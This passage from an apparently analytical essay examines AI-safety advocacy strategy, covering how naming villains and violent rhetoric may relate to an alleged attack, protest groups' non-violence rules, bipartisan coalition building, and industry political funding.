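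Transformer argues that if frightening people reliably made them violent, decades of warnings about climate change should have led to attacks on oil executives. This is a fair point, but the comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone thinks removing one oil executive would save the climate, whereas stories about AI often concern a few companies and a few years. Naming villains makes the danger look even more like something one person could stop. Advocates therefore have reason to be careful about how they name people, although no study has measured the effect, and one attack by a man who may have been psychotic isn't enough to measure it.

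PauseAI argues that its existence makes violence less likely, because without an organised movement, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, wants to "give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies extremism against technology, partly agrees. He says that ignored grievances can push a few people towards extremes, and that it would be wrong to blame the violence on the existence of protest groups. But the claim is hard to test, and the one case, Moreno-Gama's, offers little evidence. Both groups had rules against violence, and both say they enforced them with him. The rules kept talk of violence off their forums, but prosecutors say he turned to violence anyway.

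Violent language is easier to judge. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety dismissed Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. He could have said that at the start without weakening his case. Advocates can name an executive, describe a decision and demand a penalty without such language. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risk, thinks it inappropriate to blame the safety community for the attack. But he says that people can misread arguments with such high stakes as permission for extreme acts, so preventing this has to be ongoing work.

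### Keeping both parties

A coalition also has to decide which of its members' villains to name. Safety advocates start with few allies in either major American party. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Sanders was the first senator to take up the issue, which Transformer links to his politics of resisting unaccountable billionaires.

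Sanders reaches an audience that safety advocates have never had, but if he becomes the best-known supporter of a pause, Republicans may oppose it for that reason alone. In Britain, a message about reining in technology billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform voters. But American voters may associate the word "billionaires" with one party, and several of the best-known AI billionaires have taken sides in politics. A complaint about a particular decision, such as running dangerous tests without monitoring, is harder to link to a party.

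Different messengers might also help. Sherman wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because experts sound to most listeners like "strangers from a foreign land". Some advocates on the left don't want to pose as conservatives or make conservatives in the movement pose as leftists. They would prefer that each side support the other's efforts without running a joint campaign. This would let a church group and a trade union oppose the same company for different reasons, but it would also make it harder to stop either of them from using the issue of AI to attack the other party.

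Some people think safety advocates brought the industry's hostility on themselves by seeking money, government jobs and influence over policy. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said outsiders find it hard to trust advocates' stated motives when the results look the same as "deliberate power-seeking". The industry has organised a political funding network, Leading the Future, which now claims to have raised $140 million but has reported only a little over half of that.

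Others in the movement repeat the reply that this treats an unregulated industry as the natural state of things. They think advocates only gave existing opponents a reason to organise, though they accept that seeking influence may have been a tactical mistake. Both points can be true. A reasonable bill can provoke a powerful enemy, and its sponsor should plan for one without accepting blame for the fight. If the opponents are motivated by commercial interest, though, kinder words about lab leaders won't win them over. Leading the Future's donors object to the rules themselves, whereas a researcher like Boaz Barak objected to the insult.
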